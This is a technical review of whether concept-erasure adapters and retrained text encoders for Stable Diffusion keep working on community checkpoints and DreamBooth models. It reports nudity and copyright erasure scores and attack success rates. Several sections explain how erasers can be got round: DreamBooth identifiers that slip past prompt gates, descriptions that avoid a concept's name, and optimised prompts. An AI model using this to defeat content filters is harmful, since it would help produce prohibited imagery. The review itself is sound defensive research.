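These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because HPSv2 rates quality and fit to the prompt and can miss the style altogether. In the second Qualcomm paper, a native origami adapter on SSD-1B scored 0.244, while the model with no adapter scored 0.271, so a transfer that failed completely could have looked like a success.

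*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProLoRA, which transfers ordinary LoRAs between models. ProLoRA splits the weight change into a part within the directions the source matrix acts on and a part in its null space, the directions the matrix maps to zero. It then projects each part onto the corresponding space in the target model, but only for pairs of layers with a similarity of at least 0.8. The paper also uses a better measure of style, CSD-MMD, which is the distance between two sets of images in the feature space of a network trained to recognise style. A distance of zero would mean that the transferred adapter reproduces the native adapter's style exactly.

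For erasers, the most useful comparison in ProLoRA is with plain copying. When Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved an origami LoRA from SDXL to SSD-1B, the distance from the native adapter's images was 0.239 with no adapter, 0.197 with a plain copy and 0.025 with ProLoRA. Plain copying closed less than a fifth of the gap. Copying each layer's change to the most similar layer of SSD-1B helped only a little, reducing the distance to 0.166.

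Copied DreamBooth LoRAs did much better. SSD-1B scored 0.352 for similarity to the subject without an adapter, 0.475 with a copied one and 0.539 with a native one, so copying achieved about two thirds of the native adapter's gain. ProLoRA reached 0.501. For LCM-LoRA, the copy scored 0.276 on HPSv2, compared with 0.315 for ProLoRA and 0.329 for the reference adapter. How well plain copying works evidently depends on what the adapter does, even between the same two models.

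SSD-1B is a harder target than a typical community checkpoint because it has 1.3 billion parameters to SDXL's 3.5 billion and its layers don't match SDXL's one to one. Realistic Vision v3.0 has the same layers as v1.5, and ProLoRA's style distances for the three styles were 0.003 to 0.006 on it, compared with 0.013 to 0.025 on SSD-1B. Loading an adapter unchanged onto Realistic Vision therefore looks promising, but the paper reports no results for that, or for the model without an adapter.

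Unlike most LoRAs, an SPM has rank one, and the evidence on how well rank-one adapters transfer is mixed. Farhadzadeh and colleagues used ProLoRA to move LoRAs of rank 32, 16 and 1 from v1.5 to SD Efficient v1.0, a pruned version of v1.5. Between rank 32 and rank 1, the style distance rose from 0.0025 to 0.0047 for origami and from 0.0026 to 0.0042 for paintings. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has less capacity to carry information across imperfectly aligned models. For blue flames the distance fell slightly, but the rank-one adapter's HPSv2 score was only 0.126, compared with 0.265 for the native adapter, so the images had a problem that the style distance did not reflect.

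In *LoRA-X*, Farhadzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on the same pair of models, projecting ordinary LoRAs without the null-space part. The rank-32 adapter's HPSv2 score fell the most, from 0.315 to 0.247, while the rank-one adapter's fell from 0.265 to 0.236. It would therefore be premature to conclude that SPMs transfer badly because they are small.

### Why an eraser is the harder case

Neither Qualcomm paper includes an eraser among its adapters, and there are good reasons not to assume that the results carry over.

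The tests of style adapters report averages. For the blue-flame style, Farhadzadeh and colleagues generated 30 images for each of 30 prompts and averaged the scores over all 900. If the style failed to appear in 5% of a user's images, the user could discard those and generate more. But a user of a model with an eraser may be trying to generate the erased concept, and would keep the images in which the eraser failed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing the concept, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of producing it at least once. A user can improve those odds by varying the prompt to find wordings that the detector misses.

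An eraser also has to be selective, unlike most other adapters. LCM-LoRA is meant to act on every image, whatever the prompt, so it never has to tell one concept from another. Its success on a fine-tuned model is therefore no evidence that v_reg will still separate Snoopy from other dogs there. A style LoRA is similar, since its user usually wants the style across the whole picture. The DreamBooth LoRAs are a closer comparison because they respond to a particular word, but their tests used prompts containing that word, and an eraser also has to catch descriptions that never name the concept.

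An eraser also has to keep more of its effect in the new model than a style adapter does. An origami style at two thirds of its strength still looks like folded paper, and the user can increase the adapter's strength. If an eraser leaves a third of Snoopy's features, he may still be recognisable, which is what a copyright holder would object to.

Finally, an adapter that adds a style rarely has to counteract the checkpoint's own training, whereas a nudity eraser may have to. For example, Realistic Vision's maker had no reason to train the model away from origami or blue flames.

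## Results for eraser adapters loaded onto community checkpoints

The main evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and loaded them, without further training, onto v1.5 and three of the most downloaded community models: ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision V5.1 and DreamShaper 8. Their evidence for transfer consists entirely of sample images, although they call the SPM a "one-size-fits-all" solution on their project page. The erasure scores in their tables are all for v1.4, so they don't show how often a transferred SPM fails.

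### What the sample images show

In the most detailed transfer test, Lyu and colleagues examined whether an SPM trained on v1.4 with only the word "cat" would also erase the more elaborate cats that community models generate, including anthropomorphic ones. They show eight pairs of images, each with and without the SPM: four from Realistic Vision, one from DreamShaper and three from ChilloutMix. With the SPM, the cat either vanished or turned into a human-like figure, often with cat ears.

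They think the ears appear because the models associate them more with people than with cats. When they prompted the official and community models for "cat ears", they got people wearing cat ears. They attribute the human figures to the community models, whose makers often optimise them for drawing people. This fits how an SPM works. If the surrogate concept is the empty prompt, the SPM removes the cat without specifying a replacement, so the derived checkpoint probably falls back on what it usually draws.

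A cat eraser can reasonably leave a person with cat ears, but leftover features matter more for a cartoon character because Mickey Mouse's round black ears might be enough to identify him. Lyu and colleagues had a related problem when their Mickey SPM also altered pictures of Minnie. They leave open whether an eraser should remove such features or only the character as a whole.

They also transferred SPMs that replace one concept with another. They tried replacing Wonder Woman with Gal Gadot, Luke Skywalker with Darth Vader, and the Joker with either Heath Ledger or Batman. They report that these replacements worked both on v1.4 and after transfer, again based on sample images. In one respect this is a harder test than erasing a cat, because the SPM has to steer the new model towards a particular person or character.

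For nudity, Lyu and colleagues compared v1.4 and ChilloutMix, each with and without the SPM, on eight prompts from I2P, the benchmark of inappropriate requests that Gandikota and colleagues also used. Many of these prompts, such as one for a painting of a Victorian model, don't ask for nudity. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the SPM suppresses exposed body parts on ChilloutMix too. However, they also show a prompt for which it failed on community models at γ = 1 and worked only at γ = 2.

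This four-way comparison is the right design for a transfer test, but eight prompts are far too few to estimate a failure rate. If the prompts were a random sample, an eraser that failed on 31% of prompts would still succeed on all eight about one time in twenty. The same calculation applies to the eight pairs of cats, and the single pair from DreamShaper is almost no evidence of how well the eraser works on that model. Lyu and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so they did not pick the best of several attempts at each prompt, but they don't explain how they chose the prompts.

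The SPM paper had already run all 4,703 prompts on v1.4 and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. A proper measurement on ChilloutMix could have used the same method. Generating one image per prompt, with and without the SPM, would take about eight hours on a single A100 at the paper's stated speed of about three seconds per image.

### How many models they tested

Lyu and colleagues describe their results as covering about 40 concepts and "7 DMs" (diffusion models). They don't list the seven, but the models to which they applied SPMs are v1.4, v1.5, the three community checkpoints, Stable Diffusion v2.1 and SDXL, which makes seven. The last two needed SPMs of their own. (They also mention v2.0, but in their results it appears only as a comparison.)

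On this count, the transfer study covers four models, one of which is v1.5, another official release. The figure of 40 concepts also covers more than the transfer study. It presumably includes the 20 Disney characters that Lyu and colleagues erased to test how many SPMs a model can carry at once.

### How well the SPMs work on v1.4

A transferred SPM probably won't do better than it does on its own base model, so the v1.4 scores are the natural standard for judging transfer. For Snoopy, Lyu and colleagues generated 800 images per method, ten for each of 80 prompt templates. The table compares the SPM with ESD, Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia, which all change the model's own weights. Lower is better in every column except the CLIP error rate.

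| Eraser on v1.4 | CLIP score, Snoopy | CLIP error rate, Snoopy (%) | FID, dogs | FID, legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.43 | 0.62 | – | – |
| SPM | 55.48 | 20.12 | 10.11 | 7.40 |
| ESD | 44.50 | 77.62 | 45.94 | 55.18 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.81 | 5.50 | 96.36 | 55.74 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.59 | 0.25 | 75.72 | 47.42 |

The SPM does far less damage than the other methods, but on these measures it erases Snoopy much less thoroughly than ESD.

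SPM does better on artists' styles, for which Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling γ. The Van Gogh SPM lowered the CLIP score from 74.0 to 51.8, close to ESD's 50.6. The Picasso SPM reached 49.2, against 57.5 for ESD, and the Rembrandt SPM reached 32.7, against 34.5. These erasers have a stronger effect on the base model than the Snoopy SPM does, so they may still work if they lose some of that effect on another model. Nobody has published the scores on the three community checkpoints that would test this.

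The nudity SPM reduced NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts by 85.3%, after training for 15,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. Lyu and colleagues' settings for nudity include γ = 2, so a fair transfer test would use γ = 2 on both models. It would also have to use the same detector on both models' images, because counts vary a lot between labs. On the same benchmark, Gandikota and colleagues found 48% fewer exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 than from v1.4, whereas Lyu and colleagues found a reduction of less than 30%.

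### Why the scores don't show how much effect an SPM can lose

Lyu and colleagues argue that the SPM erases concepts sufficiently despite its weaker scores. CLIP compares the concept's name with the whole picture, so an eraser can lower the similarity score by spoiling the background as well as by removing the character. To test this, they trained an SPM to erase Mickey without the anchoring loss and ran it without the prompt gate. Its CLIP error rate was 78.9%, close to ESD's for Snoopy, compared with 13.5% when both safeguards were in place. In their sample images, Mickey was gone in both cases.

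Similarly, when they erased many characters with ESD, using the empty prompt as the surrogate, the images for other concepts converged on near-empty backgrounds. CLIP tends to classify such images as the surrogate, which counts as a success even if the model has also lost everything else the prompt asked for.

This defence is plausible, and Li and colleagues' experience with Snoopy, where a five-point gap in CLIP score made no visible difference, supports it. But Lyu and colleagues did not have people count how many of the 800 images still showed Snoopy, so it is impossible to say whether the SPM removes him by a wide or narrow margin.

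The CLIP score is a poor guide to whether a character has been erased. "One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All" considers Mickey erased at a CLIP score of 63.0, yet it says that Selective Amnesia, which scored 64.6 on Snoopy, often fails to remove its target. The comparison is rough because the two characters start from slightly different scores (71.9 for Mickey and 74.4 for Snoopy). If the Snoopy SPM lost half its effect on the CLIP score when transferred to DreamShaper, it would score about 65. That could mean a recognisable Snoopy in many of the images, or an unrelated cartoon in a background that CLIP associates with him.

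The base-model score also depends on which other erasers are loaded. Mickey scored 63.0 with only the Mickey SPM loaded, but 52.0 when the Snoopy SPM was loaded as well. The Snoopy SPM alone barely affected Mickey (71.5). Lyu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but because of it, a transfer test has to load the same SPMs on both models.

### Other researchers' scores for SPMs

Later papers use SPMs as a baseline, and their results differ widely. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that an SPM lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy on v1.5 from 28.3 to 19.4, the lowest score among the six methods they compared. ESD lowered it only to 25.4, which reverses the order that Lyu and colleagues found.

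Gong and colleagues appear to have trained their SPM on v1.5 rather than loading one trained on v1.4, because their comparison of computing requirements counts fresh SPM training for every model. Their results therefore probably don't measure transfer between two official releases. When they attacked the SPM with adversarial search, which looks for text vectors that bring the concept back, 47.0% of images contained nudity, compared with 92.0% for the unedited model. A similar attack success rate on a community checkpoint would therefore not show that transfer had weakened the eraser.

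A platform would probably need many erasers at once, and the evidence for SPMs in that setting is worse. Tu, Li and colleagues, in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornographic concepts from v1.4 together. With SPMs, an image classifier still recognised the erased objects in 65.0% of images and other objects in 63.5%, so by this measure the SPMs had no effect on objects. They did work on celebrities, with recognition rates of 10.0% for the erased ones and 78.5% for the others.

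Li and colleagues had found the opposite problem when they loaded 50 celebrity SPMs onto v1.4 and got only noise. The reason for the difference is unclear. The prompt gate may be part of it, and researchers who run a rival's method as a baseline have little incentive to find its best settings. The same failure on Realistic Vision would not be evidence about transfer, because these combined SPMs had already failed on the base model.

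### Later eraser adapters

Three newer methods also train small additions to a model, but their reported results are all on official releases. Moving any of these methods to a derived checkpoint would affect some of its parts differently from others.

Tu and colleagues group related concepts and train one LoRA for each group, so that a single LoRA might erase several species of bird. To keep the model's general ability to draw birds, they fix one of the LoRA's two matrices in advance and train only the other. With the fixed matrix as B and the trained matrix as A, a layer's output becomes

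Wh + ABh

where h is the text vector that enters the layer. They choose B so that Bh is close to zero for descriptions of the general concept, "bird". This works whatever W is. On a derived checkpoint with an unchanged text encoder, the LoRA should therefore still leave prompts for "bird" almost untouched. The erasure itself has no such guarantee, because training fits A to v1.4.

On v1.4, the method reduced recognition of the erased objects to 4.2% and of the erased celebrities to 7.5%. NudeNet made 121 detections, compared with 639 for the SPMs. But Tu and colleagues merge the LoRAs into one new set of weights, so they evaluate an edited v1.4 rather than a set of adapters. To transfer the erasers, someone would have to keep the separate LoRAs from before the merge or subtract the original weights from the edited ones.

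GRACE keeps its adapters separate. For each concept, Gong and colleagues run related prompts through the U-Net and find the directions in which its internal features vary most. They then train an adapter that mainly changes the features along those directions. While the model generates an image, a gate in each layer measures how much of the current features lies in those directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the adapter's strength accordingly:

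strength = σ(40(E − τ))

Here E is the measurement, τ is the layer's threshold, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A second factor adjusts the strength according to the stage of generation.

The GRACE paper tests its method on v1.5, v2.1, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, with a separate adapter trained for each. The results on the last three models therefore show how well the method works on other models, rather than whether a trained adapter transfers to them. GRACE reduced the share of unsafe images from 43.8% to 11.1% on v2.1, from 31.6% to 10.7% on SDXL and from 30.0% to 12.6% on FLUX. SPMs, which must also have been trained anew for each model, reduced it to 19.1%, 15.3% and 18.3% respectively. GRACE's relative reduction ranged from 75% on v2.1 to 58% on FLUX, so an eraser's success varies considerably between models even when it is trained on each one.

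GRACE's gate could make transfer more fragile. It runs the adapter at 88% of full strength when E is 0.05 above the threshold, but at only 12% when E is 0.05 below it. So if fine-tuning turned the concept's features slightly away from the directions measured on the base model, the gate could nearly switch off an adapter that would otherwise still work. An SPM's detector also weakens when the features turn away, but only in proportion. A platform could avoid part of this problem by keeping the trained adapter and remeasuring the directions on the derived checkpoint, though this would involve more than transferring the file.

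*Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of ordinary LoRAs, which make the same correction for every form of a broad concept such as violence. The method sorts prompts for the concept into clusters by their text vectors. At generation time, it finds the clusters closest to the user's prompt and adjusts the LoRA to suit, or turns it down if the prompt is far from all of them.

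On v1.5, the method reduced the share of images that a classifier judged unsafe from 55.0% to 0.0% for sexual prompts and from 39.5% to 5.5% for violent ones. Prompts that the P4D attack optimised against the edited model still produced unsafe images 14.5% of the time. Gong and colleagues also report that the method works on SDXL and FLUX, which is another case of method portability.

The sorting step depends only on the text encoder. If a derived checkpoint kept v1.5's encoder, every prompt would fall in the same cluster and get the same adjustments as before, and only the effect of those adjustments on the U-Net would be uncertain. With a fine-tuned encoder, a prompt could also land in the wrong cluster, which might weaken the eraser when a user asks for the erased concept.

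These results don't show whether other eraser adapters, such as Receler, DuMo and GLoCE, work on community checkpoints. The closest measurement for any eraser adapter is still Ziv and Sharif's experiment, which used two few-step models that weren't community checkpoints. The pictures from ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper are reasonable evidence that an SPM trained on v1.4 can work on those checkpoints, but they don't show how often it fails.

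## DreamBooth models, identifier words and prompt gates

An SPM uses an anchoring loss in training and a prompt gate to protect concepts it isn't meant to erase. The gate sets the adapter's strength separately for each prompt. Lyu and colleagues added it because several SPMs loaded together can still disturb pictures of other things. The gate depends only on the words of the prompt, which may be a problem with DreamBooth models, where a user can generate a subject without naming it.

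### How the gate sets the strength

The gate compares the prompt p with the erased concept's name c in two ways. The similarity s_f is the cosine similarity between their CLIP text vectors. The token overlap s_t is the share of the name's tokens (the words or word pieces that the text encoder reads) that also occur in the prompt:

s_t = |T(c) ∩ T(p)| / |T(c)|

where T gives the set of tokens in a text. The strength is whichever is larger:

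γ = max(s_f, s_t)

Lyu and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a swirling night sky above a village, in the style of Van Gogh. The prompt's similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, but it contains the whole name, so the token overlap is 1 and the SPM runs at full strength.

At strength γ, a perfect eraser with η = 1 leaves (1 − 2γ)d, where d is the change the concept's name makes to the model's prediction. At γ = 0.46, this leaves 0.08d, which a guidance scale of 7.5 amplifies to 0.6d. Trained SPMs are far from perfect, so an SPM that relied on similarity alone would probably leave much more of Van Gogh than this.

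Token overlap is a crude measure. If the tokenizer splits "Van Gogh" into two tokens, a prompt for a delivery van contains one of them, so the gate is at least half open. The gate also opens when a prompt names a concept that the model would not have drawn. Lyu and colleagues show an example where the prompt contained "Mickey" and the original model drew no Mickey, but the SPM still altered the picture.

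The formula doesn't depend on the U-Net, so if a derived checkpoint keeps the original text encoder, each prompt gets exactly the same strength as on v1.4. This is ideal for transfer when the prompt names the concept, but the gate can't respond to anything the U-Net learned during fine-tuning.

### Running an SPM without the gate

According to the instructions in CivitAI's copy of the SPM code, the gate is inactive when someone loads an SPM as an ordinary LoRA in the Stable Diffusion web interface or generates images with the code's demo notebook. The SPM then has the same strength for every prompt, and the instructions include a warning about a larger effect on other concepts.

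Lyu and colleagues measured that effect on v1.4 with an SPM for Mickey, trained with the anchoring loss. A lower FID means less damage.

| Measure | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, Mickey (lower = more erased) | 53.67 | 63.04 |
| CLIP error rate, Mickey (%, higher = more erased) | 35.12 | 13.50 |
| FID, Snoopy | 50.33 | 31.28 |
| FID, SpongeBob | 57.35 | 36.02 |
| FID, Pikachu | 42.69 | 25.62 |
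| FID, dogs | 16.52 | 7.40 |
| FID, legislators | 27.29 | 10.67 |

Turning the gate off increased the damage to every other concept, and more than doubled it for dogs and legislators. It also seems to have made the erasure of Mickey stronger, which is odd. Every Mickey test prompt contained his name, so the formula gives a strength of 1, and turning the gate off with a constant strength of 1 should have left the images identical. In Li and colleagues' test on Snoopy, the CLIP score did stay the same. The background changes that Lyu and colleagues point to don't explain why the Mickey images differed at all. Lyu and colleagues may have used a higher constant strength, which would also account for some of the extra damage.

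A similar trade-off appears in *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026), which describes another eraser with a prompt gate. The eraser leaves FLUX's weights unchanged and subtracts a vector for the concept from the model's internal text features during image generation. On FLUX.1-schnell, NudeNet made 612 detections without the eraser, 105 with the gate and 85 with a constant strength. The gate let through slightly more nudity than the constant strength, but FID against real photographs worsened by 0.28 instead of 0.67.

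CivitAI uses SPMs on its own image generator to block child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content. It trains several SPMs on different concepts and merges them into one file, as people do with LoRAs. A merged file has only one strength, so it can't open the gate for one concept and close it for another. A constant strength is an advantage here because users can't reduce it by rewording the prompt.

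### What an identifier does to the gate

DreamBooth reuses a rare token already in the model's vocabulary instead of adding a new one, and this token was "sks" in the earliest Stable Diffusion version, according to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024). After training, a user needs only the identifier and the class noun to generate the subject (*Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation*, 2025).

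Suppose someone trains a DreamBooth model on pictures of Snoopy captioned "a sks dog", and a platform loads the Snoopy SPM with its gate on. The prompt "a sks dog on a beach" doesn't contain "Snoopy", so the token overlap is zero and the strength equals the similarity. If the similarity were 0.2, the gate would stay nearly shut, even if the U-Net could draw Snoopy perfectly. Even a perfect eraser with η = 1 would then leave 0.6d. After guidance at 7.5, that becomes 4.5d, compared with 7.5d without an eraser.

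This is an inference from the formula, and the similarity of 0.2 is an assumption. There appears to be no published test of an SPM on a DreamBooth model. Lyu and colleagues mention DreamBooth only to distinguish adding concepts from erasing them. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) warn in *M-ErasureBench* that erased concepts can return in personalised generation, a risk they say most work on erasers overlooks.

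Fine-tuning the text encoder could change the similarity. DreamBooth training typically adjusts the encoder as well as the U-Net, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The base model can already draw Snoopy, so the easiest change in training might be to move the vector for "sks dog" towards the one for "Snoopy". The gate would then open further if it used the fine-tuned encoder. If it used a separate, unmodified copy of CLIP, the similarity would stay the same.

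### Prompts that describe a concept without naming it

Some evidence suggests that similarity alone can be enough. Konovalova and colleagues searched the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark with a deliberately broad list of terms and found only 72 that mentioned nudity in any form. For nearly all the rest, the token overlap with "nudity" must be zero, yet the SPM cut NudeNet's detections on v1.4 by 85.3%.

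That result may not be much evidence about Snoopy, because Lyu and colleagues made the nudity SPM much stronger, with η = 3 and a strength of 2. The gate's formula can't exceed 1, so the 2 must either multiply the gate's value or replace it, and they don't specify which. If it replaces the value, the test provides no evidence about similarity. If it multiplies the value, a perfect eraser would cancel the concept completely at a similarity of 0.125, whereas the Snoopy eraser in the example above needs 0.5.

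Konovalova and colleagues tested Snoopy himself on FLUX.1-schnell, with three descriptions that avoid his name. The table shows CLIP scores against the word "Snoopy".

| Prompt | Without eraser | With SHIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.0 | 14.4 |
| Charlie Brown's dog | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| the Peanuts dog | 25.4 | 16.7 |
| Schulz's beagle character | 22.4 | 14.2 |

The eraser clearly still works, and for the last description the final score is as low as when the prompt names Snoopy. But SHIFT's gate opens more easily than an SPM's. On this model, it reached full strength at a cosine similarity of just 0.15, where an SPM with no token overlap would run at 15% strength.

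"Charlie Brown's dog" also has a meaning that a text encoder can relate to Snoopy, whereas DreamBooth's makers chose identifiers with almost no meaning. The SHIFT results therefore show that a gate can do more than match keywords, but not that it would recognise "sks dog". Konovalova and colleagues also didn't test prompts optimised to get past the gate.

Keeping the gate open wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) show that erased concepts can return when the prompt describes them without naming them, such as a dog described as a loyal companion with a wagging tail, or Van Gogh described through Arles, starry nights and thick brushwork. ESD and UCE, two of the erasers in their examples, change the weights and have no prompt gate, so their failures must have another cause. An SPM's own detectors could miss an identifier in the same way.

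### Three relationships between the subject and the erased concept

How much an identifier matters depends on how the concept the DreamBooth model has learned relates to the one the SPM is meant to erase. The table gives an example of each relationship.

| DreamBooth subject | Erased concept | Prompt | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's dog | Van Gogh | "a sks dog in the style of Van Gogh" | 1 |
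| A user's cat | Cat | "a sks cat" | 1 |
| Snoopy | Snoopy | "a sks dog" | 0 |

**When the DreamBooth subject is unrelated to the erased concept**, the SPM should work about as well as it does on other lightly fine-tuned checkpoints. Suppose the subject is a dog and the erased concept is Van Gogh's style. The user still has to name Van Gogh to get his style, so the gate opens fully, and training on a few photographs of the dog is unlikely to change much about how the model paints Van Gogh.

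SHIFT roughly measures transfer when prompts name the concept. Konovalova and colleagues computed style vectors on FLUX.1-schnell, applied them to the related model FLUX.1-dev, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each image was in the artist's style. For a group of older artists, GPT-4o recognised the style in 68.3% of images without the eraser, 20.0% with the transferred vectors and 10.0% with vectors computed on FLUX.1-dev itself. For modern artists, the share fell from 88.3% to 31.7% with either set of vectors. The transferred vectors kept most of the effect, though the models are not Stable Diffusion and the eraser is of a different kind.

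The gate also helps preserve the appearance of the user's dog. When the prompt is just "a sks dog", the gate can reduce the Van Gogh SPM's strength. Without the gate, the SPM acts at constant strength on every picture of the dog, and its training with the anchoring loss did not include this dog.

**The subject is an instance of the erased concept.** With a cat eraser, the word "cat" in Ruiz and colleagues' standard caption, "a [identifier] cat", opens the gate. The SPM also learned to detect this word, so its detectors have a reasonable chance of firing. The remaining risk is that the identifier carries enough of this cat's appearance to bring it back even after the SPM has removed the effect of "cat".

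The closest evidence is sample images from community checkpoints that weren't DreamBooth models, in which a cat SPM with its gate on removed elaborate, human-like cats. The result for a DreamBooth model would also depend on the caption. If the owner had trained the model on "a sks tabby", the token overlap with "cat" would be zero, so only the similarity could open the gate.

**The subject is the concept that the SPM should erase.** Given the mechanism, a gated SPM should often fail in this case, as in the Snoopy example, because the user doesn't need to type "Snoopy" and has a good reason not to. The same applies to an artist's style learned under an identifier. There seems to be no direct evidence for either case, though *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that DreamBooth training could restore concepts in models that already had an eraser.

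The SPM would be more likely to work here at a constant strength, but it would also do more damage to other pictures. The layers that process the prompt would receive "sks dog" instead of "Snoopy", the word the SPM was trained on, so their detectors might not fire. But the SPM also covers the layers that process the image, which Gandikota and colleagues found could contribute a concept's features even when the prompt doesn't name it. If Snoopy's features in those layers still resembled those in the base model, the SPM could suppress some of them there.

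A platform that knows the identifier could instead add it to the names the gate checks, so that "sks" also activates the Snoopy SPM. This would cause less damage than running the SPM on every prompt, but the uploader would have to disclose the identifier. Even at full strength, the SPM might not suppress the new Snoopy.

Newer erasers with prompt gates could have the same weakness. They include Gaussian Core LoRA, by Gong and colleagues, and the method in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which selects among several erasers by matching words or text vectors. GRACE's gate might do better because it uses features inside the U-Net and could respond to Snoopy even when the prompt doesn't name him.

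## Replacing the text encoder instead of adding an adapter

SPMs work inside the U-Net. Another kind of portable eraser is a retrained text encoder, which turns prompts for the concept into vectors that no longer convey it. This encoder can replace the one in DreamShaper or any other checkpoint that uses the same type. The U-Net can still generate the concept, but the vectors it receives no longer clearly specify it.

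To compare this with an adapter, split a derived checkpoint into its text encoder, T + Δ_T, and its U-Net, U + Δ_U. T and U are the base model's weights, and the two Δs are the changes from later training or merging. Loading an SPM gives

T + Δ_T and U + Δ_U + γE

while replacing the encoder gives

T + E_T and U + Δ_U

where E_T is the change that the erasure training made to the base encoder. The replacement overwrites Δ_T and leaves the U-Net exactly as its maker published it.

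An SPM has to detect the concept from signals inside a U-Net that fine-tuning may have altered. A replacement encoder avoids that problem because it produces the same vectors for a prompt in every checkpoint. The only uncertainty is how each checkpoint's U-Net responds to them.

Replacing the text encoder discards Δ_T, the fine-tune's own changes to the encoder. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, argue that community models often leave the encoder unchanged, in which case nothing is lost, but they give no figures. DreamBooth training typically does change the encoder, so replacing it could weaken the link between an identifier and the subject it was trained to generate, such as a user's dog.

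A replacement encoder may not help much with a DreamBooth model of Snoopy either. If its maker trained only the U-Net, with the caption "a sks dog", the encoder never learned to link that phrase to Snoopy. Erasure training tries to preserve the vectors for unrelated words, so the U-Net would receive nearly the same vectors as in its DreamBooth training and could still draw him. This is an inference, and there appears to be no published test of it.

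### How to train the encoder

In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) first tried applying ESD's loss to the text encoder of v1.4 instead of its U-Net. Only 3.52% of their optimised prompts still produced nudity, compared with 73.24% for ordinary ESD, but the model's other pictures became much worse, with their FID against real photographs rising from 16.70 to 59.10.

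Zhang and colleagues' own method, AdvUnlearn, repeatedly looks for prompts that bring nudity back and trains the encoder against them. It also keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's on 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" some everyday object. This raised the attack success rate to 21.13% but brought the FID down to 19.34. When they applied AdvUnlearn to the U-Net instead, the attack success rate was 64.79% with a similar FID of 19.88. For this method at least, the encoder is the better place to defend against optimised prompts.

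Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that AdvUnlearn takes 1,170 minutes to train, while their own method, S-GRACE, takes four. Both methods alternate between finding inputs that revive the concept and training the encoder against them, but S-GRACE's erasing step compares only text vectors and never runs the U-Net.

Let v be the original encoder's vector for the concept's name, w its vector for one of the optimised inputs, and u the retrained encoder's vector for that same input. The erasing part of the loss is

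[1 + cos(u, v)] + 1.2 · [1 − cos(u, w)]

The first term pushes the new vector away from the concept, and the second keeps it close to the input's original meaning. If v and w both have length 1, the best direction for u is 1.2w − v, which is roughly the original meaning with the concept subtracted. For example, if v and w have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the best u is almost perpendicular to v.

A third term keeps the vectors for a list of other prompts from changing. When Yin and colleagues removed either the second or the third term, no attack succeeded, but the model also stopped producing usable pictures, with an FID of about 90.

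### Nudity tests on four models

AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE both report numerical transfer results, which are missing for SPMs. Each trained a text encoder to erase nudity on v1.4, put it into v1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen without further training, and measured how often optimised prompts still produced nudity. Yin and colleagues started from 142 prompts from the I2P benchmark and judged one image per prompt with NudeNet.

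In the table, "before" means with the model's own encoder and "after" means with the replacement. The reduction is the percentage of the starting rate that the eraser removed, and the share retained is that reduction divided by the reduction on v1.4. The FID and CLIP scores are for captions of everyday scenes. A lower FID and a higher CLIP score are better.

| Encoder | Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Reduction (%) | Share retained (%) | FID, before → after | CLIP score, before → after |
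|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-GRACE | SD v1.4 | 100.00 | 12.68 | 87 | – | 14.05 → 15.01 | 31.34 → 29.44 |
| S-GRACE | SD v1.5 | 95.74 | 22.70 | 76 | 87 | 13.90 → 12.27 | 31.39 → 30.75 |
| S-GRACE | DreamShaper | 90.14 | 43.97 | 51 | 59 | 21.50 → 20.06 | 31.75 → 30.79 |
| S-GRACE | Protogen | 83.10 | 23.24 | 72 | 82 | 18.55 → 16.39 | 31.87 → 31.15 |
| AdvUnlearn | SD v1.4 | 100.00 | 21.13 | 79 | – | 16.70 → 19.34 | 31.1 → 29.0 |
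| AdvUnlearn | SD v1.5 | 95.74 | 16.20 | 83 | 105 | 16.86 → 19.27 | 31.1 → 28.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | DreamShaper | 90.14 | 61.27 | 32 | 41 | 23.01 → 27.40 | 31.2 → 29.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Protogen | 83.10 | 42.96 | 48 | 61 | 20.63 → 24.47 | 31.4 → 29.8 |

Both encoders reduced nudity on every model, and both did worst on DreamShaper. S-GRACE retained more of its effect than AdvUnlearn on the two community checkpoints, but DreamShaper with S-GRACE still produced nudity for 44% of the optimised prompts.

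AdvUnlearn seems to work better on v1.5 than on v1.4, where Zhang and colleagues trained it, but the difference is about seven prompts and could be chance. The gap between DreamShaper and Protogen is less likely to be chance. With S-GRACE, about 62 prompts succeeded on DreamShaper and 33 on Protogen.

The two papers report the same starting rates for all four models, to the second decimal place. Yin and colleagues say they reuse published results where the settings match, so they probably took these rates from the AdvUnlearn paper. If so, the before and after figures for S-GRACE come from different researchers' runs, and small differences in setup could have shifted the reductions by a few points.

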